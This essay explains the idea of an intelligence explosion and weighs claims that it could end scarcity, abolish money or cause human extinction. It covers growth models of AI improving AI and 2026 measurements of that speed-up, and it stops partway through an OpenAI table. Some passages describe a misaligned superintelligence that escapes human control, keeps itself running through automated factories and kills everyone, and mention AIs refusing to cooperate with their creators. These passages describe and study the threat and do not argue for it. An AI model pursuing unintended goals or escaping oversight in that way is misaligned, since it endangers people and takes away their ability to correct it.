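# Could an intelligence explosion end scarcity, make money obsolete or cause human extinction?

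## The three predictions and the ideas behind them

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. Technologists and researchers who take it seriously disagree about where it would lead, but three predictions come up often.

The first prediction is that scarcity would end, because machines would produce almost everything people need at very little cost. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, looks forward to "radical abundance" (Lichtenberg 2026, in *Fortune*). The second is that money would become obsolete, which Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, expects within ten years. The third is that humanity would die out, because AI far more capable than people, and indifferent to what they want, would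 kill everyone on purpose or as a side effect.

Hope and fear about AI often appear together. In *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, a July 2026 interview in The Economist, Musk says that AI can move him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, links "unprecedented health and prosperity" to AI tools and "potential human extinction" to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. One of the main disagreements in the subject is whether anyone could get the full benefit of AI tools without building superintelligence.

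The three predictions are logically separate. Scarcity could end, in one ordinary sense of the phrase, while people still used money for the things they had to compete over. Extinction doesn't depend on either of the other two. An AI system able to transform production might also be able to kill everyone, and it could do so before any prices fell.

### What economists mean by scarcity

In everyday speech a thing is scarce when there is little of it, but economists use the word differently. Their usual starting point is Lionel Robbins, who taught at the London School of Economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) defined economics as the science that studies human behaviour "as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020) notes in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance*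 that people often credit the essay with the definition of economics that is still the most widely used.

Robbins reached this by thinking about a man who lives alone. The man wants both income and leisure, doesn't have enough of either to satisfy him, and can spend any given hour on only one of them, so he has to choose. He wouldn't need to choose if he had enough time and means for everything he wanted. He also couldn't choose if his means had only one possible use. Manna from heaven might be in short supply, but someone who can neither trade it nor save it for later has no way to economise on it. Robbins called air a "free" good because there is so much of it that nobody gives up anything when someone breathes a cubic foot.

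The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative a person gives up by making it. Something is scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another use of it.

By this definition, a thing can be very cheap and still scarce. Suppose a coat takes as many resources to make as two pairs of shoes, and robots then cut the resources needed for both by 90 percent. The same resources now yield ten times as many coats or ten times as many shoes. But making a coat still means giving up two pairs of shoes, so anyone who wants more of both still has to choose. The choice disappears only when people have all the coats and shoes they want and no other use for the resources. Robbins allowed for this possibility, imagining creatures with so few wants that every good was free to them. In an essay of 1930, John Maynard Keynes partly expected humans to come to resemble such creatures.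 Whether they could depends on what people want, which better machines don't determine.

Robbins also rejected an older view that economics studies the causes of material welfare. He pointed out that orchestra players earn wages, which a theory of wages has to cover, even though their work has nothing to do with material welfare. The older view has the same difficulty with time, since everyone has twenty-four hours in a day and must divide them. Even if potatoes and coats were unlimited, people would still have a limited number of evenings to hear musicians play.

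If a limited lifetime is enough to make a person's choices economic, no technology short of immortality could end scarcity, and perhaps even immortality couldn't. A reader could fairly object that this settles the argument too easily. Most people who talk about the end of scarcity mean something more modest, though they don't all mean the same thing.

### Three readings of the end of scarcity

A song and a seat at the singer's concert bring out the differences, with the help of a few terms from economics.

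The price of a good is what a buyer has to pay for one unit of it. Its marginal cost is the extra cost of producing one more unit: if C(q) is the total cost of producing q units, the marginal cost of the next one is C(q + 1) − C(q). Suppose that recording a song costs $50,000 and that each download costs a tenth of a cent. The total cost of q downloads, in dollars, is then 50,000 + 0.001q, and the marginal cost is a tenth of a cent whether ten people want the song or ten million. When sellers compete, prices tend to move towards marginal cost, so a song can become almost free to the listener. (Somebody still has to find the $50,000, and sales at that price won't cover it.)

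A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. A song is non-rival, since a million people can play it at the same moment, but a seat at a concert is rival. If the hall has 2,000 seats and 10,000 people want to come, 8,000 will be disappointed, even in a very rich world. Robots might build a larger hall cheaply, but the singer would have no more evenings to perform, and not everyone could sit in the front row.

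In the weakest reading of "the end of scarcity", everyone has food, housing, medicine, and probably a fair amount of comfort. Abundance is a good word for this. It doesn't require a song to be free, let alone a concert seat. But the goods do have to reach people, and producing enough for everyone doesn't guarantee that. When Musk predicted that money would stop mattering by 2036, the investor Vinod Khosla replied that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, interprets this as a quite different argument from Musk's, that producing abundance and sharing it are separate problems and solving one doesn't guarantee solving the other.

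On a stronger reading, most goods become nearly free, as recorded songs already are. For physical goods, the cost of making one more would have to fall so low that hardly anyone kept track of it. Many writers call this condition post-scarcity, and they usually concede that some goods would stay scarce. Concert seats would probably be among them.

On the strictest reading, nothing is scarce. Everyone who wanted a seat would have one, and nobody would give up anything to get it. Even the free song fails this test, because it takes four minutes that the listener could have spent on a different song. Scarcity in Robbins's sense would end only on this reading, which is also by far the least plausible.

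Much of the confusion about AI and abundance seems to come from switching between these readings. Even a convincing argument that AI could feed and house everybody wouldn't show that nobody would need money, because that conclusion needs a much stronger premise.

The gap is easier to see from the three functions of money that textbooks list. Money is a medium of exchange, which people accept as payment, so a baker who wants shoes need not find a shoemaker who wants bread. It is a unit of account, in which people state prices and compare the price of a loaf with a month's rent. It is also a store of value, which lets people sell something today and buy something else next year.

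If basic needs were met and nothing else changed, all three functions of money would remain useful. If most goods were nearly free, people would pay for things less often, but they would still have something to pay for as long as anything was scarce. The concert hall, for example, would still have 2,000 seats to allocate among 10,000 people. It could hold a lottery or let people queue, but it could also charge, and then the audience would need something to pay with.

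Money could also disappear while scarcity remained. Robbins used two examples to argue that exchange is a "technical incident", secondary to scarcity. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has no money but must still make hard choices. The planners of a communist society must divide labour between food and entertainment, whether or not their citizens use money. So a society could abolish money by political decision without first becoming rich, and becoming rich would not by itself make money pointless.

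### Post-scarcity in politics and fiction

The hope that machines will free people from want is much older than AI. Bastani (2020), in *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, traces it to the *Grundrisse*, notebooks by Karl Marx first published in German in 1939 and in English in 1973. Marx argued there that competition forces business owners to replace workers with machines, which reduces the labour needed for each product. Capitalist owners use the savings to make more products, but Marx thought the same machines could give people free time under a different system. He called the world of scarcity and necessary work the "realm of necessity" and included socialism in it. Only communism, with its much greater plenty, would belong to the "realm of freedom".

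The American anarchist Murray Bookchin gave the idea its best-known political name, post-scarcity. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, a collection first published in 1971, Bookchin (1986) wrote that his century stood "on the threshold of a post-scarcity society". His evidence included machines that automatically make other machines, which is close to what people now expect from robots. But he thought it absurd to equate post-scarcity with a large quantity of goods. The term also had to cover the kind of life those goods made possible, including security, freedom and an end to the domination of some people by others.

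Bookchin also linked abundance with destruction, decades before the current argument about AI. He wrote that the technology that could liberate people in a society built around human needs would inevitably destroy them in a society built around "production for the sake of production". He feared ecological destruction, and his remedy was to change who held power and for what purpose. The case for extinction by AI only partly overlaps with his, because even a just and well-organised society could lose control of machines that pursue aims nobody chose.

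Meanwhile, novelists and screenwriters had been filling in the details. In Damon Knight's novel *A for Anything* (1961), an inventor gives away a device that can copy any object, including itself. Material goods become free almost overnight. Human labour is then the only thing still worth owning, and the society that emerges depends on slavery. In the more optimistic *Star Trek*, a machine called the replicator makes objects on demand, and people on Earth have given up money. But the Ferengi, a species of traders in the same stories, charge for using their replicators, so the machine's effect depends on who controls it and on what terms.

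The fullest picture of a society without money is probably the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Banks (1994) explains how it works in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*. Machines do all the manufacturing, and human labour has become something like play or a hobby. Simple machines run the factories, so that no conscious machine has to work against its will. Banks calls this a society "where material scarcity is unknown and the only real value is sentimental value".

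Even so, the Culture has not abolished scarcity in the strict sense. Its largest ships still need raw material. Most citizens think it wasteful for one person to have a private starship. Political power is spread so thinly that anyone who wants a lot of it has to settle for elaborate games or leave. Banks in effect describes a society where most goods are free and social norms limit demand for much of the rest.

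Banks also assumes a good deal about AI. The Culture's AI systems, the Minds, run its ships and habitats and are fond of people. Banks admits that real AIs might "refuse to have anything to do with their human creators", and suggests that the design of their software could make cooperation more likely. That is reasonable for a novelist, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who cites the Culture as a forecast, because the story would be a catastrophe without the Minds' reliable goodwill.

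Aaron Bastani, a British political writer, updated the Marxist version in his book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He argues that information, labour, energy and resources are all becoming permanently cheaper, and he looks to automation, solar power, asteroid mining, gene editing and food made without animals to carry the trend further. *Fully automated luxury barbarism*, a review in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, says the book is interesting because it claims that technology could remove the scarcity on which capitalism depends. That claim rests on goods getting steadily cheaper, so it supports the view that most of them could become nearly free. It is weaker support for anything beyond that, for the reason illustrated earlier with coats and shoes.

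### From faster AI research to a world without money

Marx and Bookchin expected machines to take over production. The present argument differs mainly in its first step, the claim that machines will also take over the research that improves machines. This could make the whole process much faster.

The argument is that AI speeds up AI research, so better systems arrive sooner. Through new inventions and robots that do physical work, those systems make production faster, larger in scale and less costly. Prices then fall, which changes what people need money for or removes the need altogether.

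Any of these steps could fail even if the others held. AI research might speed up while factories and power stations took as long to build as ever. Costs might fall while a company with no competitors kept its prices high. Manufactured goods might become almost free while land and concert seats did not. Even if each step is likely, the whole chain may not be. Someone who gave each of the four steps an 80 percent probability, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all four together a probability of about 41 percent. The numbers are only an illustration, but they are a reason for some caution about claims that better AI would obviously end money.

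The extinction prediction shares only its first step with the other two. It requires AI research to produce systems powerful enough to overwhelm humanity. In its best-known form, it also requires those systems to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. It does not require cheap goods, but faster production would still matter because robots and automated factories could let a misaligned system act in the physical world and keep itself running without human workers. So evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is relevant to all three predictions, while evidence that land or concerts will stay expensive counts against the end of money but hardly at all against extinction.

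## How AI that improves AI could set off an explosion

### Good's argument

I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion some years before the paper that made the idea famous. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine good enough to design a better one. Good wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

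The version people usually quote came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

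Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine with average human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Someone had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much. But he added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, since the human race might become redundant.

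He concluded more than his premises support. If a machine beats people at every intellectual activity, it can design a better machine than people can, but it doesn't follow that the new machine would be much better or would come soon. For example, the first machine might design a successor 10 percent better than itself, which might design one 5 percent better, with the gain halving each time. The machines would then keep improving forever but never become more than about 21 percent better than the first.

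Recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each AI system helps make its successor, doesn't have to produce an explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's claim as a question about growth rates, asking how much extra intelligence you get by reinvesting the intelligence you have. Economists have since put much the same question into equations.

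### The standard model

Let A be the capability of an AI system, on some numerical scale. The usual starting point is

rate of improvement = k × A^r

The constant k sets the overall speed, and r sets how strongly current capability affects the rate of progress. If r is 0, better AI doesn't speed up progress, and A rises in a straight line. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is between 0 and 1, A gains more each year than the year before, but the percentage gain shrinks. If r is above 1, the percentage gain keeps rising, and growth is explosive.

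Small differences in r greatly affect how A grows. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, then after t years A = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)) for any r other than 1, and A = e^t for r = 1.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.1 | 97.7 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 54.6 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With r = 1.2, the first doubling takes about eight months, and each later doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years, so in the model A goes to infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. After one year, though, the three cases are still close enough that ordinary measurement errors in A would make them hard to tell apart.

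The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. His paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the singularity as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then. The model could still fit a large part of the growth. In the last column of the table, A has grown more than three-thousandfold by year four, a year before it becomes infinite.

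Where does r come from? Several recent models borrow an account of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

percentage rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work, because twice as many people working at once usually make less than twice the progress. The exponent β (beta), which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out.

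With a fixed number of human researchers, progress in this model slows down. AI changes that because better AI also means more researchers. If AI does all the research, the research workforce is C × A, where C is the computing power (compute) that the company devotes to research and A is how efficiently the AI uses computing power. Putting that into Jones's equation and holding C constant gives r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is explosive when λ is larger than β.

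Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling A doubles the AI workforce, which raises the pace of research by 52 percent, but the remaining ideas are harder to find, which lowers it by 24 percent. The growth rate of A therefore rises by about 15 percent with each doubling, which is the r = 1.2 case. If β is 0.8 instead, the greater difficulty lowers the pace by 43 percent, which outweighs the gain from the extra researchers, and r is 0.8.

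In principle, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from a technology's history. If the technology has advanced at a steady percentage rate while its research workforce grew, the extra researchers must have just offset the rising difficulty. The ratio is then the technology's growth rate divided by the growth rate of the research effort. If AI algorithms had improved faster than the research effort behind them grew, that would suggest an r above 1.

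### Feedback between fields and through the economy

The argument so far assumes only one kind of research, carried out on a fixed stock of chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a network of fields in which research and automation in one field make research in the others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop, in which better software might, for instance, help engineers design better chips, which can then run more AI researchers. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas.

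A toy example with invented numbers shows how fields that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. Let A be software and B chip technology, both starting at 1. Software improves at a rate of A^0.8 × B^0.3 a year, and chips at B^0.8 × A^0.3. If chips stood still, software would follow the r = 0.8 column of the table. If both improve, A and B stay equal, so each improves at a rate of A^1.1 a year and the model reaches a singularity at year ten.

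Money can have the same effect. Go back to software alone, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 and so r = 0.8. Now let the company earn more as its AI improves, and spend the income on compute, so that C rises with the square root of A. This adds half of λ to the exponent and again brings it to 1.1. (In practice there would be a delay, since data centres take time to build.)

Davidson and colleagues use a much more general model than this, and they calibrated a simple simulation of it to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The result held despite bottlenecks, as long as further tasks were automated fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it isn't a forecast of a singularity by 2032. Much of what sceptics dispute is whether automation will spread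 fast enough to overcome the bottlenecks.

In this work, A measures computational efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of compute provides, and the AI systems do research about as well as a human. Ord points out that this models a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers of roughly human ability keeps growing. He regards that as something of a lower bound, because the same researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But nobody in this line of work has quite modelled the intelligence explosion that Good described.

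### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the A^r model, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity, but Ord shows that this result depends on the formula. If the rate of improvement is A × log(A), for example, percentage growth keeps rising forever but A is finite at every date. The doublings get shorter roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. The rate could take this form if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew. Ord concedes that few formulas give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

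The gap becomes much wider once Ord accounts for the time each trip around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. A company has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before that model can help with the next one. The standard equation leaves out this delay because it treats every tiny improvement as contributing immediately to the next.

If each loop in the r = 1.2 example takes exactly one year, A goes from 1 to 2 after the first loop, then to 4.3, then to about 10. At year five, when the continuous version reached infinity, A is about 76. By year ten it is about 300,000. The percentage gain rises every year, so growth is explosive, but it never reaches a singularity.

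The same is true of any fixed generation time, however steeply the gains increase. By any given date the company has been around the loop a finite number of times and made a finite gain each time, so the total is finite. A singularity requires the time per loop to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many loops to fit into a finite period. Ord borrows an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who wrote in 1985 about AI researchers that keep doubling the speed of computers and therefore their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. When the loop shrinks like this, adding the same amount to A each time would be enough to produce a singularity.

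Real generation times probably can't get close to zero. Ord mentions loops that take decades (developing a successor to the light-based process that prints the most advanced chips), months (finding better ways to train a model) and seconds (rewriting the software around a model). The very short loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects their benefits to run out quickly unless something else improves too.

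If Solomonoff's loop could never take less than a month, there would be no singularity. But after just under four years, computers would still be doubling in speed every month, or becoming about 4,000 times faster each year.

Ord finds it plausible that progress will follow roughly this course. It begins at the exponential pace that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the work, the loop gets shorter and percentage growth rises. This explosive phase lasts until the loop can't get any shorter. Growth then settles at a new and much faster exponential rate, and eventually it levels off. The ceiling might be a limit of intelligence itself, or it might be much lower because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data.

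This is a good reason not to take the six-year singularity literally, but a much weaker reason to expect progress at a comfortable pace. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring ten years of progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, since so much depends on them.

### How many researchers can work at once

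The standard model also assumes that multiplying the number of researchers by a given amount always speeds up progress by the same factor, however many there already are. With λ = 0.6, a company that multiplied its workforce by 100,000 would progress a thousand times as fast and do a year's work in about nine hours. If it multiplied its workforce by 100,000 again, a year's work would take about 32 seconds.

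In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues that adding researchers can't speed up research without limit. He asks the reader to imagine trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and some of those steps can't start until others finish. Duplication also achieves less in research than in manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles the number of robots made, but a second team that produces the same blueprint as the first adds little.

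Trammell therefore adds a limit to the model. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs to research or the "parallelization technology" that lets people and machines divide up the work, do it simultaneously and combine the results. Examples include a good simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates a team of AI agents. He thinks this technology has usually kept up, and that a shortage of researchers has mattered more. Automation could reverse that by making researchers extremely plentiful.

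The outcome then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the conventional result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion happens more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

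The earlier figures of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 can roughly illustrate these cases. If every additional AI researcher can do useful work, r is 1.2 and the singularity comes at year five. If the number who can usefully work at once rises only as A^0.8, r falls to 1.08 and the singularity comes after twelve and a half years. If it rises as A^(2/3), r is exactly 1 and growth is only exponential. Such limits would be hard to see in historical data from a period when researchers were scarce, which is why Trammell considers the usual evidence incomplete.

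He names two constraints on AI research. The first is what he calls serial depth, which means that a training run includes computations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs side by side, but only faster chips or some other advance will shorten each run. Serial depth is also a reason to expect a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes. The second constraint is coordination. A million AI researchers need a million tasks that don't duplicate each other, and they need to learn from one another's results.

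AI systems may be far better at this than people. Copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and share code and experimental records. Trammell expects that the switch from human to machine research could bring a large one-time jump. Individual systems could also get smarter, regardless of how many there are. But today's copies tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

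Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual way of predicting one, and especially its timing, omits a number that hardly anyone has studied. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how far they get in a fixed time. At some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then measure how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

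### Thorstad's objections

Ord and Trammell accept the general approach and modify it. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that the growth assumptions deserve much credence to begin with. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human and bring about a fundamental break in history. (He uses "singularity" for that break, so his target doesn't strictly require anything to go to infinity.)

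He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that rapid growth today isn't enough, because rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026, which is now almost over. Ord's view of singularities partly answers this argument. Economists have found that population growth did accelerate over a very long stretch of history, so a model of this type can describe a great deal before it fails, but this is little help in predicting when it will fail.

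Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas get harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because companies made up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity with more labour and capital. Using AI researchers wouldn't remove the problem, because the difficulty lies in the ideas themselves.

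This is true, but it doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because the standard model already includes it as β, and what matters is whether λ is larger than β. Under Moore's law, doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, while research effort grew roughly eighteenfold. The technology's growth rate was therefore about five times that of the effort, so λ would be about five times β. It still wouldn't be safe to conclude that AI chip designers would set off an explosion, because chip factories also need capital and time, and β could rise sharply as engineers approach physical limits.

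The same arithmetic affects Thorstad's criticism of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the intelligence explosion widely known. Bostrom calculated how fast AI improves by dividing the design effort by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. In one case, he assumed that recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence. Once the AI does most of its own design work, that amounts to r = 2, and in Bostrom's example intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. To support the assumption about recalcitrance, he cited the historical doubling of computer capacity with roughly constant effort.

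Thorstad correctly replies that the effort was nowhere near constant, but correcting that mistake changes less than it seems to. If effort rose eighteen-fold while capacity rose three-million-fold, the effort per additional unit of capacity still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. His criticism also depends on the claim that intelligence has grown far more slowly than hardware.

He also has evidence for this from chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, where exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

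Ord raises a difficulty for this argument, though he doesn't mention Thorstad. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of winning. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither description is obviously correct. Switching from a measure to its logarithm can also make explosive growth look ordinary, but it can't remove a singularity, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

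This weakens the inference from linear scores to slow growth in intelligence, though it doesn't show that intelligence is growing fast. Thorstad can still reasonably ask for a measure on which the claimed growth is real and gives AI the powers people attribute to it. Davidson and colleagues measure efficiency, which meets only half that demand. Efficiency measures show how much AI labour there is, but Ord himself doubts that unlimited compute would make present kinds of AI good at everything, particularly at tasks where there is no clear way to score an answer.

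Thorstad's remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, and chip factories, mines and power supplies all take time to build. Davidson and colleagues can answer this objection only if AI keeps taking over the tasks that remain. As for physical limits, transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Ord also expects growth to level off, but he and Thorstad differ over how much that matters. A ceiling a thousand times above human ability would leave room for nearly everything that people hope or fear from an intelligence explosion, while a ceiling just above human ability would not, and no one has a good estimate of where the ceiling is.

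Thorstad and Ord largely agree that limited evidence can't settle whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers defended the explosion partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person: a relatively small advantage in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it can't show what would happen over many rounds of self-improvement. Ord argues from the mathematics that whether a process has a singularity depends on its whole course, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude one. He would still count an r above 1 as evidence in favour, but would also want to know how r has been changing, and how far and how fast the loop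 can shorten.

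## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

Models of an intelligence explosion leave open how much improvements in AI speed up AI research. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released internal figures on this, and Anthropic let an outside group examine its data. The companies measured different things, so their figures are hard to compare.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It studied internal test scores, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true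 multiple were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on which models METR includes. Its estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because it adds newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR also warns that Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up.

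The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found acceleration in public data on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. But METR could also have underestimated the change, because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes lagged behind the models' practical effects.

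METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If that estimate is right and Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old pace, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without the extra help from AI.

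METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Mowshowitz accepts that, judging by public models alone, someone could argue that progress has kept its old pace apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos, but thinks the newer unreleased models rule that out. Even if the pace were steady, AI could still be helping. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow unless something made up for it, and AI could be doing that.

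Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

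This is partly because research needs compute as well as labour. In July, a researcher at METR guessed that Anthropic's research as a whole would go twice as fast once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. If the same relationship held at higher levels, a twelvefold gain in productivity would make the company's research about four times as fast, which is twice METR's central estimate. Counting lines of code can also mislead, because AI may use more code than a person would for the same function, and some of what it writes may be too unimportant for anyone to have written before.

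Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

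Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much", and describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations but uses model access they provide, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public version understated the acceleration, so it did not simply endorse the company's account.

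METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis, and METR isn't confident in the finding because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Time horizons

METR also tests public models, and its best-known measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, many of them in software, then tested models on the same tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, but it doesn't necessarily spend an hour on them itself.

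The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) had put the long-run doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days, which is a little less than fourfold growth a year.

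AI speeding up its own development could explain the shorter doubling time, but so could more compute or a better training method.

Naam's more basic objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that testers can score a model automatically only on tasks with clear criteria for success, and real work is messier. Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing.

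### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published some of the data Naam relies on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, complete research tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

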